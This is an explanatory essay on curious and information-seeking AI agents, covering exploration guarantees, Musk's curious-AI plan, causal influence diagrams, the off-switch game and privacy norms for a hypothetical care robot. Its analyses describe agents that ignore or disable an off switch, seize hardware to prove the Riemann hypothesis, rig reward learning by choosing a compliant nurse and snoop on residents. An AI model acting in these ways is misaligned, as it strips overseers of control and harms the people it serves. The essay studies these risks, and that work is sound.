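Suppose the care robot passes the top of a staircase every day. It has rolled off the top step nine times and will never do so again. A second world could be identical except that the tenth time the robot rolls off, it receives the maximum reward from then on. A computer program could simulate this second world, and nothing the robot has seen rules it out. There, the robot passes up the maximum reward every day, so its expected reward never approaches the best possible. The guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one, so a robot with the guarantee has to roll off the step a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh and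 a twelfth.

If each fall has at least an ε chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n falls is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this upper bound is 37% after 100 falls and 0.004% after 1,000.

The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot that already receives perfect reward loses nothing by ignoring the staircase. Cohen and colleagues add that existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

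The robot can escape destruction only if it eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. One stair gate wouldn't be enough, since every other danger would have to be removed too. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer harm itself. They point out that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The word doesn't suit every agent, though, since being unable to destroy itself doesn't make a chess program worse at chess.

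The proof works for any event that the agent's record of actions and observations could show, not just destruction, so it also applies to the robot injuring a resident. Either the robot injures a resident at some point, or it eventually stops having the opportunity.

The theorem doesn't specify when any of this would happen. It also applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. A designer who rules out worlds with a prize at the bottom of the stairs can build a curious robot that avoids the stairs. AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually do well in every computable environment, and it may stop exploring once the likely benefit is too small. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other may start giving 1 at some unknown time but gives nothing until then. At the start, trying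 the uncertain button once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of another try is less than 0.46, so the agent gives up on it.

The theorem doesn't cover the pure information seeker either, because that agent's guarantees are about knowledge rather than reward. It avoids traps to protect its future learning, but presumably it can avoid only those it has some reason to expect.

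People also manage without a guarantee of asymptotic optimality. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and was bothered by never being able to find out. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. More general replacements for the guarantee are hard to find. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant observed that weaker guarantees tend to reduce to ordinary expected utility maximization.

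### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has proposed giving a real AI a goal of this kind. Shortly after launching xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that it would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", a remark quoted in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critical reply by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk preferred this to programming in a morality because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because an AI taught what is good might flip to the opposite.

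Musk made the argument again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Mars is "kind of boring" compared with Earth, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would rather see how humanity develops than look at a lot of rocks.

For this to work, developers must be able to give an AI the goal of curiosity. The AI must then find people more interesting than anything it could replace them with, stay interested in them, and treat them well because of that interest.

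Alexander doubts that developers can reliably give an AI any particular goal. Training rewards behavior that looks curious, and many different goals produce that behavior. An AI might learn to explore jungles and distant moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain it knew everything about it. This AI would be maximizing certainty, like the robot that locks the door, and its trainers might not be able to tell it from a real knowledge seeker. Musk told Patel that xAI was developing tools to trace an AI's mistakes and possible deception back to their origins, and called this a solvable problem. Alexander also points out that the flipping problem applies to a curious AI, which could flip into one that prefers moon rocks.

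An AI probably won't become curious in this sense on its own if it can calculate the value of information instead. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare adopting curiosity to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries. Even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with the more efficient calculation. They aren't replying to Musk, but if they are right, such an AI would study people only as long as what it learned was useful for something else.

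Seeking truth doesn't give an agent good aims. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics, but nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be a fair defense of the scientists, but it doesn't show that being right about physics gives anyone good aims.

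If developers managed to build a knowledge seeker, it would probably find people more interesting than Mars, as Musk claims, because it would expect to learn more from people it can't yet predict than from another rock. Patel raised a harder comparison by asking why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into.

Musk's reply is the best defense of the argument. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical, while the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and could never see how people might have developed. This is sound in terms of information gain, because one more copy of a familiar robot adds almost no information. The loss of humanity would also be permanent, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to learn has a reason to wait. The defense is weaker if the robots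 aren't identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds and still leave people on Earth, and Musk agreed that robots would do most of the work of colonizing the galaxy.

The AI's interest might not last. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. The proof for Inq also suggests that the interest could run out, because an agent with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. Learning about human society could take a very long time because society keeps changing, but an information seeker places no value on changes it regards as random. Once it had nothing more to learn from people, it would be like the agent that had finished learning its maze, with no reason to prefer keeping them to any alternative.

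An AI's interest in humans would not ensure that it treated them well. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half suffering as a control group. It might also decide that the efficient way to study people is to dissect a few thousand of them and simulate the rest.

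By 2026, Musk was making weaker claims for the idea. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", that trying was better than not trying, and that people wouldn't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He had also added to the goal that the AI should increase the "scope and scale" of consciousness, and he planned to remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand *human* consciousness. That reminder is an instruction to value people directly, which curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, read the interview as showing that Musk cared little whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

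Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

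## Information as a means to other goals

An AI that only followed orders would still gather information, because knowing more would help it carry out most orders better. It would do this even if nobody rewarded it for learning and the orders didn't mention knowledge.

An agent learns how its environment works by observing it, so better observations lead to better predictions and more reward later. Hibbard (2014) therefore concludes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AI agents will make observations "even if other agents consider the observed information secret." An agent can also learn more by adding cameras and other sensors, or by improving the ones it has.

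One of Hibbard's examples is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which reads its crew's lips and finds out that they plan to turn it off. In another, an imaginary company called Omniscience supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. The company's central AI learns who everyone's friends and business partners are, and how people influence one another. The chief executive can't follow any of this and tells the AI to maximize profits. The AI can earn more by knowing about people's private lives, even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

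*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless somebody counteracts them. Hibbard objects to the word because it suggests goals that compete with the agent's utility function. In Hibbard's model, an agent spies on people only if spying raises its expected utility, and a utility function can also express people's preference not to be spied on.

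That makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Whether an agent has a reason to learn a secret depends on its task and what it already knows. For example, a care robot with no medicine to deliver has no use for the bathroom camera, however private its images are.

### Which facts are worth knowing

A designer can draw a *causal influence diagram* to see which facts a task gives an agent reason to learn. The diagram is a graph with a node for each decision, payoff and other relevant variable. An arrow from A to B means that A affects B. If B is a decision, the arrow means that the agent knows A when it decides.

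*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat and is rewarded according to the person's fitness. The best recommendation depends on how active the person is, which the program can't observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. It also receives an estimate of walking distance, which other software calculates from the step count alone.

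A variable has value of information if seeing it before deciding would raise the program's expected payoff. Physical activity has value of information, and so does the step count, because it is a clue to activity. The estimated distance doesn't, because it gives no information beyond the step count.

The graph alone can show that a variable isn't worth knowing. One variable can be informative about another only if an open path of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. What the agent already knows can close a path or open it:

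- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B closes the path.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path stays closed until the agent knows B or something that B affects.

The collider is the least intuitive case. A burglar and a small earthquake can each set off a house alarm, and normally neither is evidence about the other. But once the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

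A variable can have value of information only if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects it to a payoff that the decision affects. The variable also can't be an effect of the decision, because the agent would have to observe it before acting. The estimated distance has no value of information because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the program already observes.

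Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that no test based on the graph alone could do better. If a variable passes, it is worth knowing for some set of probabilities and payoffs, but it may be worthless for the actual ones. For instance, the care robot's microphone passes, but listening once is worth nothing if the resident is in the bedroom 95% of the time.

An agent can have a reason to know something its designers have given it no way to observe. It may then infer that thing from what it does observe, as the calorie program infers activity from steps. If the diagram leaves out part of the real world, the agent may also find a way to observe that thing directly. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

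Hiding one variable can make another more valuable. In an example from the 2021 paper, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects grades through the quality of its teaching. If the program sees the school, race has no value of information, but the predictions still depend indirectly on race. The university can prevent this by hiding the school from the program. Race then has value of information, so the program would use it if it had access.

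The same thing happens to the care robot if somebody disconnects its microphone. The camera's value rises from an average of 1, for a robot that has already listened, to 2 for a robot that can't listen.

### Gaining by changing what the agent measures

The calorie program would give better advice if a firmware update made the tracker more accurate, so it would gain from changing its own measuring instrument, even though an accurate step count doesn't by itself make anybody fitter.

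A variable has *value of control* if the agent could raise its expected payoff by choosing how that variable behaves. To find variables that might have it, a designer first deletes the diagram's arrows to the decision from observations that don't help the agent decide. Only variables that still have a path to a payoff, following the arrows forward, can have value of control. The agent would gain from direct control if the path avoids the decision, and may gain by deciding on better information if the path goes through it.

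The table applies both tests to the calorie program, assuming that the program knows which firmware the tracker runs. It includes two variables that Everitt and colleagues added to show that the tests can give different results.

| Variable | Worth knowing? | Worth controlling? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes, because exercise improves fitness |
| Step count | Yes | Yes, because a more accurate count improves the advice |
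| Estimated walking distance | No | No |
| Skill of the tracker's designer | No, because the program already knows the firmware | Yes, because a better designer would make a better tracker |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes, because they are a sign of exercise | No, because dirtying clothes makes nobody fitter |

The program in the diagram can only recommend calories, so it can't affect the tracker. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that this kind of analysis includes things an agent can't bring about. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, and a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair, but neither fact helps predict what the program or the pilot will do.

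An *instrumental control incentive* takes the agent's abilities into account. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but a variable X behaves as if the agent had decided differently. The decision itself and its effects that don't pass through X stay the same. If this would change the expected payoff, the agent's influence over X matters to it. The agent has the incentive if this is true for every optimal policy. In the graph, this requires a path that follows the arrows from the decision, through X, to a payoff.

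Everitt and colleagues apply this to a program that chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. For example, strong emotions may make a user's clicks easier to predict, so the program may get more reward by choosing posts that provoke them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the program has no such incentive on them because it can't change them. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

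Even a system that only answers questions can have this kind of incentive. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for correct answers therefore has a reason to influence the world through them. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution in 2017, the *counterfactual oracle*. A biased coin decides whether people read an answer, and the system is rewarded for being right only when they don't, so a rewarded answer can't have influenced anybody.

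The diagrams normally cover one decision at a time, so to apply them to the care robot, we can fix the rule it uses to choose a door and look only at its choice to switch the camera on. The camera affects the picture, the picture affects which door the robot picks, and the door affects the payoff. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the picture. If it is instead deciding whether to lock the bedroom door, that decision affects the payoff through the resident's location, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on where the resident is.

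The camera also distresses the resident, but no arrow leads from that distress to the payoff, so the robot causes distress without having an incentive to. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition. This exclusion is sensible for predicting what an agent will try to do, but a designer who checked only for harmful incentives would wrongly conclude that the resident was safe.

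The graphs also don't show how strong an incentive is, and their accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what affects what. Everitt and colleagues mention a sequence of moves in *Super Mario* that lets the player run any code they like. A designer drawing a graph of the game would not have included an arrow from jumping to the scoring software.

### Why an agent may never be sure enough

Sensors, computers and energy help an agent gather information and do nearly everything else. Omohundro therefore includes acquiring resources among the basic drives. Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals.

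Hibbard gives a harmless example from a program written in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program improved greatly when Hibbard had it count its own available moves minus its opponent's. Its aim was still only to win, but opponents often had just one or two legal moves left.

An agent with a small, finite goal might seem to have no use for endless resources. Bostrom considers one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Then it could check again. The argument has five premises:

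1. The agent's payoff depends on whether it has really reached its goal, not on whether it reports that it has.
2. The agent can never be completely certain of this, because its sensors or memory may be faulty.
3. Each further check makes an error less likely, because the agent can correct any mistake it finds.
4. More resources allow more checks or better ones.
5. The agent has nothing better to do, and the resources cost it less than the extra checks are worth.

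If all five hold at every stage, the agent keeps acquiring resources.

The third premise is easy to overlook. If the paperclips had already left the factory and the agent couldn't replace a bad one, it would gain nothing by checking them.

The fifth premise does most of the work. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it reports the right number of paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of an error starts at 0.01, each check halves it, and each check costs the agent one millionth. After n checks, its expected payoff is

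1 − 0.01 ÷ 2ⁿ − n ÷ 1,000,000

The thirteenth check raises the chance of being right by 0.00000122, slightly more than the penalty for making a check. The fourteenth would raise it by only 0.00000061, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops after 13. If there is no penalty, every check is worth making and the agent never stops.

| Cost of each check | Checks made | Remaining chance of error |
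|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 3 | 0.00125 |
| One millionth | 13 | 0.0000012 |
| One billionth | 23 | 0.0000000012 |
| One trillionth | 33 | 0.0000000000012 |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero |

Making the penalty for each check a thousand times smaller adds only ten more checks, but this depends on every check using the same amount of resources. Suppose each check takes twice as much computing as the one before, starting with two units. If the penalty per unit is one millionth, the agent makes 6 checks and uses 126 units. If it is one trillionth, the agent makes 16 checks and uses 131,070 units. So an agent can make few checks and still use a lot of computing if the penalty per unit is small enough.

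The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose the camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that spoils every count in the same way. The agent still stops after 13 checks with that camera, but its remaining chance of error is now about 0.0001. A different sensor that revealed the fault would be worth up to 0.0001, a hundred times the cost of an ordinary check. An agent that is still uncertain after repeated checks therefore has a reason to use a new source of information, which may be a camera that belongs to someone else.

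### What would make it stop

Diminishing returns alone don't stop the agent, because a tiny gain is still better than none, but they limit how much it would give up for more certainty. The agent that stops after 13 checks expects to earn about 0.9999858, so becoming completely certain without giving anything up would gain it only another 0.0000142. Taking over somebody else's computers to become more certain wouldn't be worthwhile if doing so had more than about a 1 in 70,000 chance of losing the agent its payoff.

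Almost any competing consideration would outweigh this weak incentive. An agent with another job waiting would lose more by leaving that job undone. Bostrom includes this condition when he says that the paperclip agent keeps testing only if no other action has a higher expected utility. But a weak incentive is enough when nothing in the agent's payoff opposes it. If the payoff gives no weight to the harm to the computers' owner, a gain of 0.0000142 is enough to outweigh that harm.

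Real agents also have limited precision. A computer that stored the expected payoff as a standard 64-bit number would round it to exactly 1 after 48 free checks. The agent would then have no preference between checking again and stopping.

Agents usually have some reason to limit effort, and they can do so by knowing less. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. For an artificial agent, the reason is often a penalty the designer chose. A penalty on the agent's own electricity use discourages it from checking things on its own computer, but not on anyone else's.

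Discounting can help if the agent gets no reward until it reports. If waiting for each check reduces the value of the reward by a thousandth, the agent makes three checks and reports. A deadline works in a similar way, since checks after the deadline can't affect the result. But discounting doesn't discourage an agent from acquiring resources when both the resources needed and the benefits lie in the future. Bostrom imagines an agent that launches space probes to collect material. Today, the agent places almost no value on either the material that a probe launched in 100 million years will bring back or the resources needed to launch it.

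An agent could also be a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that is good enough. If the count only has to be right with probability 99.9%, four checks are enough. However, a plan with a million checks also meets the standard, and so does one that first takes over a data center. A satisficer has no reason to prefer or reject such plans. It reliably stops at four checks only if it also prefers the plan that uses the least effort, and then the designer again has to decide what counts as effort.

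### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known story about an agent taking too many resources to answer a question involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an AI that is given the task of proving it and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Humanity dies out in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but the story's point doesn't depend on the problem being unsolved.

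The AI in this story can learn by reasoning, without observing anything. The ideal agents in the theory of the value of information already know everything that follows logically from what they know, so they would learn nothing from a proof. Real agents have to do the calculations, which use computing time, much as taking a sensor reading uses resources.

Minsky's example resembles the one about paperclips, but the incentive is much stronger because the paperclip agent has almost certainly succeeded already, while the AI looking for a proof may never find one. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for a proof, has a 40% chance of finding one on its own hardware, and would have a 90% chance with a thousand times as much. The extra hardware would raise its expected reward by 0.5, about 35,000 times as much as complete certainty would have added for the agent that had checked its paperclips. The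 AI would try to seize the hardware even if there were a 55% chance that the attempt would fail and leave it with no reward.

Hard, unfinished tasks therefore seem more dangerous than leftover doubt about finished ones, because an AI that has found a proof can check each step mechanically and remove most of the doubt. The scenario still requires an AI that can take the hardware and whose payoff leaves out the people who need it. Without those assumptions, a 50-point improvement in its chances would give the AI a reason to rent a bigger computer, but not to take one.

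### Agents that are unsure what people want

If the problem is that the agent's reward doesn't account for people, a designer could build an agent that tries to do what people want and has to learn what that is. Hibbard favors a version of this in which an AI learns human values statistically instead of following rules.

Such an agent may have a reason to let people turn it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described this in a model called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A sensible person allows the action only when U is positive, so compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

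E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by deferring. This is the value of information about U, with the person's decision serving as the observation. It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't be expected to hurt.

Suppose the care robot is considering keeping the bathroom camera on in case the resident falls. It estimates a 60% chance that the resident would welcome this, worth 4, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.4 on average. Letting the resident decide is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the robot leaves the off switch alone.

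The robot has less reason to defer to the resident as it learns more. The last column below shows how often the resident could choose wrongly before the robot would do better by going ahead.

| Chance that the resident would welcome the camera | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to a resident who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
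| 95% | 3.55 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The robot can find out what the resident wants by asking or by reading their private messages, and either way the information is worth 2 to it at the start. If asking takes time and reading doesn't, it will read the messages. Once it is certain what the resident wants, it has no reason to keep deferring, so in this model reading the messages also removes the protection that the off switch provided. Hibbard, whose AI would have to learn about everybody's values, admits that the design is "collectivist and intrusive."

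Ryan Carey criticized the off-switch argument in the 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Carey argued that a shutdown command gives the robot useful information only if its designers have described the possible rewards correctly. Errors in that description can remove the robot's incentive to obey.

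For example, the care robot's programmers might forget that a resident could object to a camera. The robot then considers only two possibilities, that the camera is worth 4 to the resident or that it is worth 1. It should go ahead in both cases, so the resident's decision gives it no useful information. If the resident presses the off switch, the robot can explain this only as a mistake. If there is any chance of such a mistake, the robot calculates that it is better to ignore or disable the switch.

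Carey argues that a robot should obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small part of its software that the designers have verified. This seems to me a sound objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because the robot then defers only in cases its designers thought of, and people most need an off switch in cases the designers did not foresee.

### Influencing the answer

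An agent that learns its goal from people can influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may steer the learning toward a reward that is easier to earn, refuse to learn, or act as if it were learning something it already knows.

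Suppose the care robot has to ask a nurse whether it may use the bathroom camera, and the nurse's answer becomes part of its reward function. The robot already knows that the day nurse will say yes and the night nurse will say no. Its best policy earns 9.67 per delivery with the camera and 9 without it, so it waits to ask the day nurse. It gets the higher reward but learns nothing about what the resident wants.

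The robot will wait even if the delay loses it 0.3 under either nurse's rule, because it still expects 9.37, which is more than 9. It would have scored higher under both rules by asking the night nurse at once and then making the same delivery without the delay. It doesn't do this because the night nurse's rule would then be the one that counted. Armstrong and colleagues show that agents of this kind can make choices that are worse than an available alternative under every reward function they might learn.

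A learning process is called *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change what the agent expects, on average, to learn. Ordinary evidence has this property, and the proof that free information never hurts relies on it. The robot that chooses its nurse can change what it expects to learn, so the proof doesn't apply.

A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that it works by learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't determine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is true only if the agent considers a rich enough set of possible environments. Suppose a coin toss chooses the nurse, but the robot decides which nurse goes with heads. The robot can't make a yes more likely, so the process is unriggable, but the answer still depends partly on the robot's choice.

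In a causal influence diagram, the robot that waits for the day nurse has an instrumental control incentive on the nurse's answer. Everitt and colleagues use the same terms to describe the fear that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseer. Making the process uninfluenceable would remove that incentive, for example by basing the rule on what the resident wanted before the robot arrived. The robot would still have a reason to find out what the resident had wanted, and the resident's old messages might be the best evidence.

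## When gathering information becomes intrusive

Reading a resident's old messages might help the care robot do what the resident wants, but most people would still call it snooping. The value of information can't explain this objection, because it measures only how much an answer would help the agent do its task. It doesn't account for whom the information is about, how the agent gets it or where it goes afterwards.

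People use the word "intrusive" for several different problems:

| Problem | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive sensing | Observes people or systems through a channel they have not accepted or that disturbs them | The robot looks into the bathroom, but only to see whether anyone is there |
| Over-acquisition | Takes in personal or protected data that its task does not need | The robot has permission to check delivery times and copies the resident's whole medical file |
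| Disclosure | Passes information to somebody who shouldn't have it | The robot tells a neighbor what the medicine is for |
| Sensitive inference | Works out a private fact from data that don't state it | The robot concludes from footsteps at night that the resident has a bladder problem |

Each of these problems can happen without the others, and they need different remedies. Collecting less data doesn't help a resident who objects to the camera, and removing the camera doesn't protect the medical file. But one action can cause two of the problems. If the robot asks a neighbor whether the resident is back from the clinic, it gathers information and also reveals the visit. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, points out that even a database query can reveal which records an agent is looking for.

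### What fits the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, developed a widely used account of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. For example, Zimmer (2005) notes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that sharing details of one's physical condition is appropriate in a medical setting, but sharing one's salary is not.

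In a later version of the theory, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing it on, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant.

Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. A care assistant can learn where a resident is by knocking on the bathroom door and getting an answer, and a robot can learn the same thing with a camera. But the resident hears the knock and can choose what to reply. The camera also records a picture, which anyone with access to the robot's files may see.

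Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People on film can't see who is watching them, though the cameras' defenders say that any passerby could see the same people. Huskic Beslic, Gillsjö and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, interviewed 17 people in Swedish care facilities who lived with a ceiling sensor and camera. Some wanted a light to come on so they would know when staff were looking.

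On this account, privacy means that information goes where it should, not that it stays secret. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor therefore gives up no privacy.

The existing norms may be bad, however. Nissenbaum starts by presuming in their favor, then compares how the old and new practices affect people's interests, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning can also support sharing information against a patient's wishes, such as reporting an infectious disease to public health officials.

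Nissenbaum concedes that established norms may simply suit the powerful, and that some new practices have no clear precedent. Using a robot with a camera in the bathroom may be one such practice. Her theory is therefore more useful for identifying what a new device changes than for deciding whether to allow it.

### What the purpose needs

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires organizations to state specific, legitimate purposes for collecting data about people. The data they hold must be relevant to those purposes, sufficient for them and "limited to what is necessary", a principle called *data minimization*. Organizations must also be able to show that they comply.

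*Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that an organization should process personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The British regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more, but its guidance also covers holding too little. For example, a robot that knew only the residents' first names might give medicine to the wrong person.

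"Necessary" is a stricter standard than "valuable". After a sound from the bedroom, the bathroom camera is still worth 0.27 to the care robot, but the robot hardly needs it because it is already 97% sure the person is in the bedroom.

Data minimization is also only as strict as the stated purpose. A robot meant to bring medicine to the right room doesn't need data on how well the resident slept, but if its purpose is to learn as much as possible about the residents, every picture is relevant. An explicit reward for information gives an agent that kind of open-ended purpose, so data minimization can't limit the agent until somebody decides what the information is for.

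### Putting a price on privacy

The care robot films the bathroom after hearing a sound there because using the camera then adds 3.08 to the value of the medicine decision, and the penalty for using it is only 0.5. The calculation doesn't include the resident's loss of privacy.

Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 4 to that loss. Using the camera now brings a total penalty of 4.5, which is more than 3.08, so the robot leaves the camera off and follows the sound.

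The designer also has to decide when the loss occurs. The camera films nobody if the bathroom is empty, so perhaps the loss of 4 should count only when the resident is inside. After a bathroom sound, this is 69% likely, so the expected loss from looking is 0.69 × 4 + 0.5 = 3.27, which is just enough to keep the camera off. But if the microphone breaks, the robot has only the overall rate to go on, which is 20% of deliveries. The expected loss from looking then drops to 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 = 1.3. The camera is worth 2 without the microphone, so the robot would switch it on for every delivery.

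Counting only the moments when someone is in view probably understates the harm. Huskic Beslic and colleagues interviewed residents, some of whom were uneasy because they couldn't tell when the camera was active.

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, applied the same approach to web search. A search engine can give better results if it knows personal facts about the user, such as location or past searches. They score a set of such facts as

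information gain about what the user wants − λ × privacy cost

The loss of privacy depends on how easily the facts identify the user and how sensitive they are, and λ converts that loss into the same units as the gain. Krause and Horvitz surveyed more than 1,400 people about what they would share in return for better results. They found that a small amount of personal information can provide most of the benefit.

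They also describe an alternative: getting as much information as possible while keeping the loss of privacy below a fixed limit. In a single unchanging problem, a large enough penalty for losing privacy can keep the camera off just as a limit does. The penalty and the limit differ when the stakes change, since a penalty large enough for an ordinary delivery may be too small for an urgent one. A strict limit keeps the camera off however valuable the delivery is, but also when the resident is lying injured on the floor.

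The argument for weighing loss of privacy against benefit is that people accept some loss for a good enough reason, as many do when they agree to a fall sensor. But the benefit may go to someone else. A search user who gives up some privacy gets better results, whereas a bathroom camera may mainly save time for the staff. An agent that does the weighing itself also relies on its own estimate of the benefit, even though it has something to gain.

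A reasonable compromise is for people to do the weighing in advance. They can set a limit with exceptions for emergencies and review it openly, while the agent treats it as fixed. This resembles Nissenbaum's approach, in which a norm holds by default but people can examine and change it.

### Five questions about an inquiry

The value of information, contextual integrity and data minimization each cover part of the problem. Together they suggest five questions for separating acceptable from harmful inquiry. The middle column lists the answers for the care robot when it has just heard a sound from the bathroom.

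| Question | Bathroom camera | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change a decision the agent was given? | Yes, it could send the robot to the other door | Theory, once somebody has said which decisions belong to the agent |
| Would a less intrusive source do? | Yes, a sensor that reports only whether the room is occupied | Theory for how useful the source is, moral judgment for how intrusive it is |
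| Has somebody with the right to do so authorized the channel? | Not unless the resident has agreed | Law and moral judgment |
| Does looking alter what the agent observes? | Possibly, if the resident starts avoiding the bathroom | Evidence, then moral judgment about whether the change is acceptable |
| Does the calculation include other people's costs? | No, only the 0.5 for running the camera | Moral judgment about which costs count and how much |

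A robot needs both a reason and permission to use its camera. The camera is useful for the delivery, but that doesn't authorize the robot to use it. And a resident's permission to use a camera for falls doesn't give the robot a reason to watch when nobody has fallen.

There is no fixed ranking of how intrusive different sources of information are. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults’ Acceptance*, a 2024 review of research on cameras in the home, found several studies in which older people accepted motion sensors or microphones but unanimously rejected cameras. However, staff interviewed for *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (2023) thought that some residents minded a camera less than having somebody walk into the room. The staff may have been wrong, so it is better to ask each resident.

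Having technical access to information doesn't mean an agent is authorized to gather it. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. A signed form may not settle the matter either. The Swedish residents signed one when they moved in, but participants said they wouldn't have accepted such a camera in their former homes. Declining health had changed what they would tolerate. The older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) wanted to be able to switch monitoring off, partly to protect the privacy of visiting grandchildren, which a resident's signature doesn't obviously cover.

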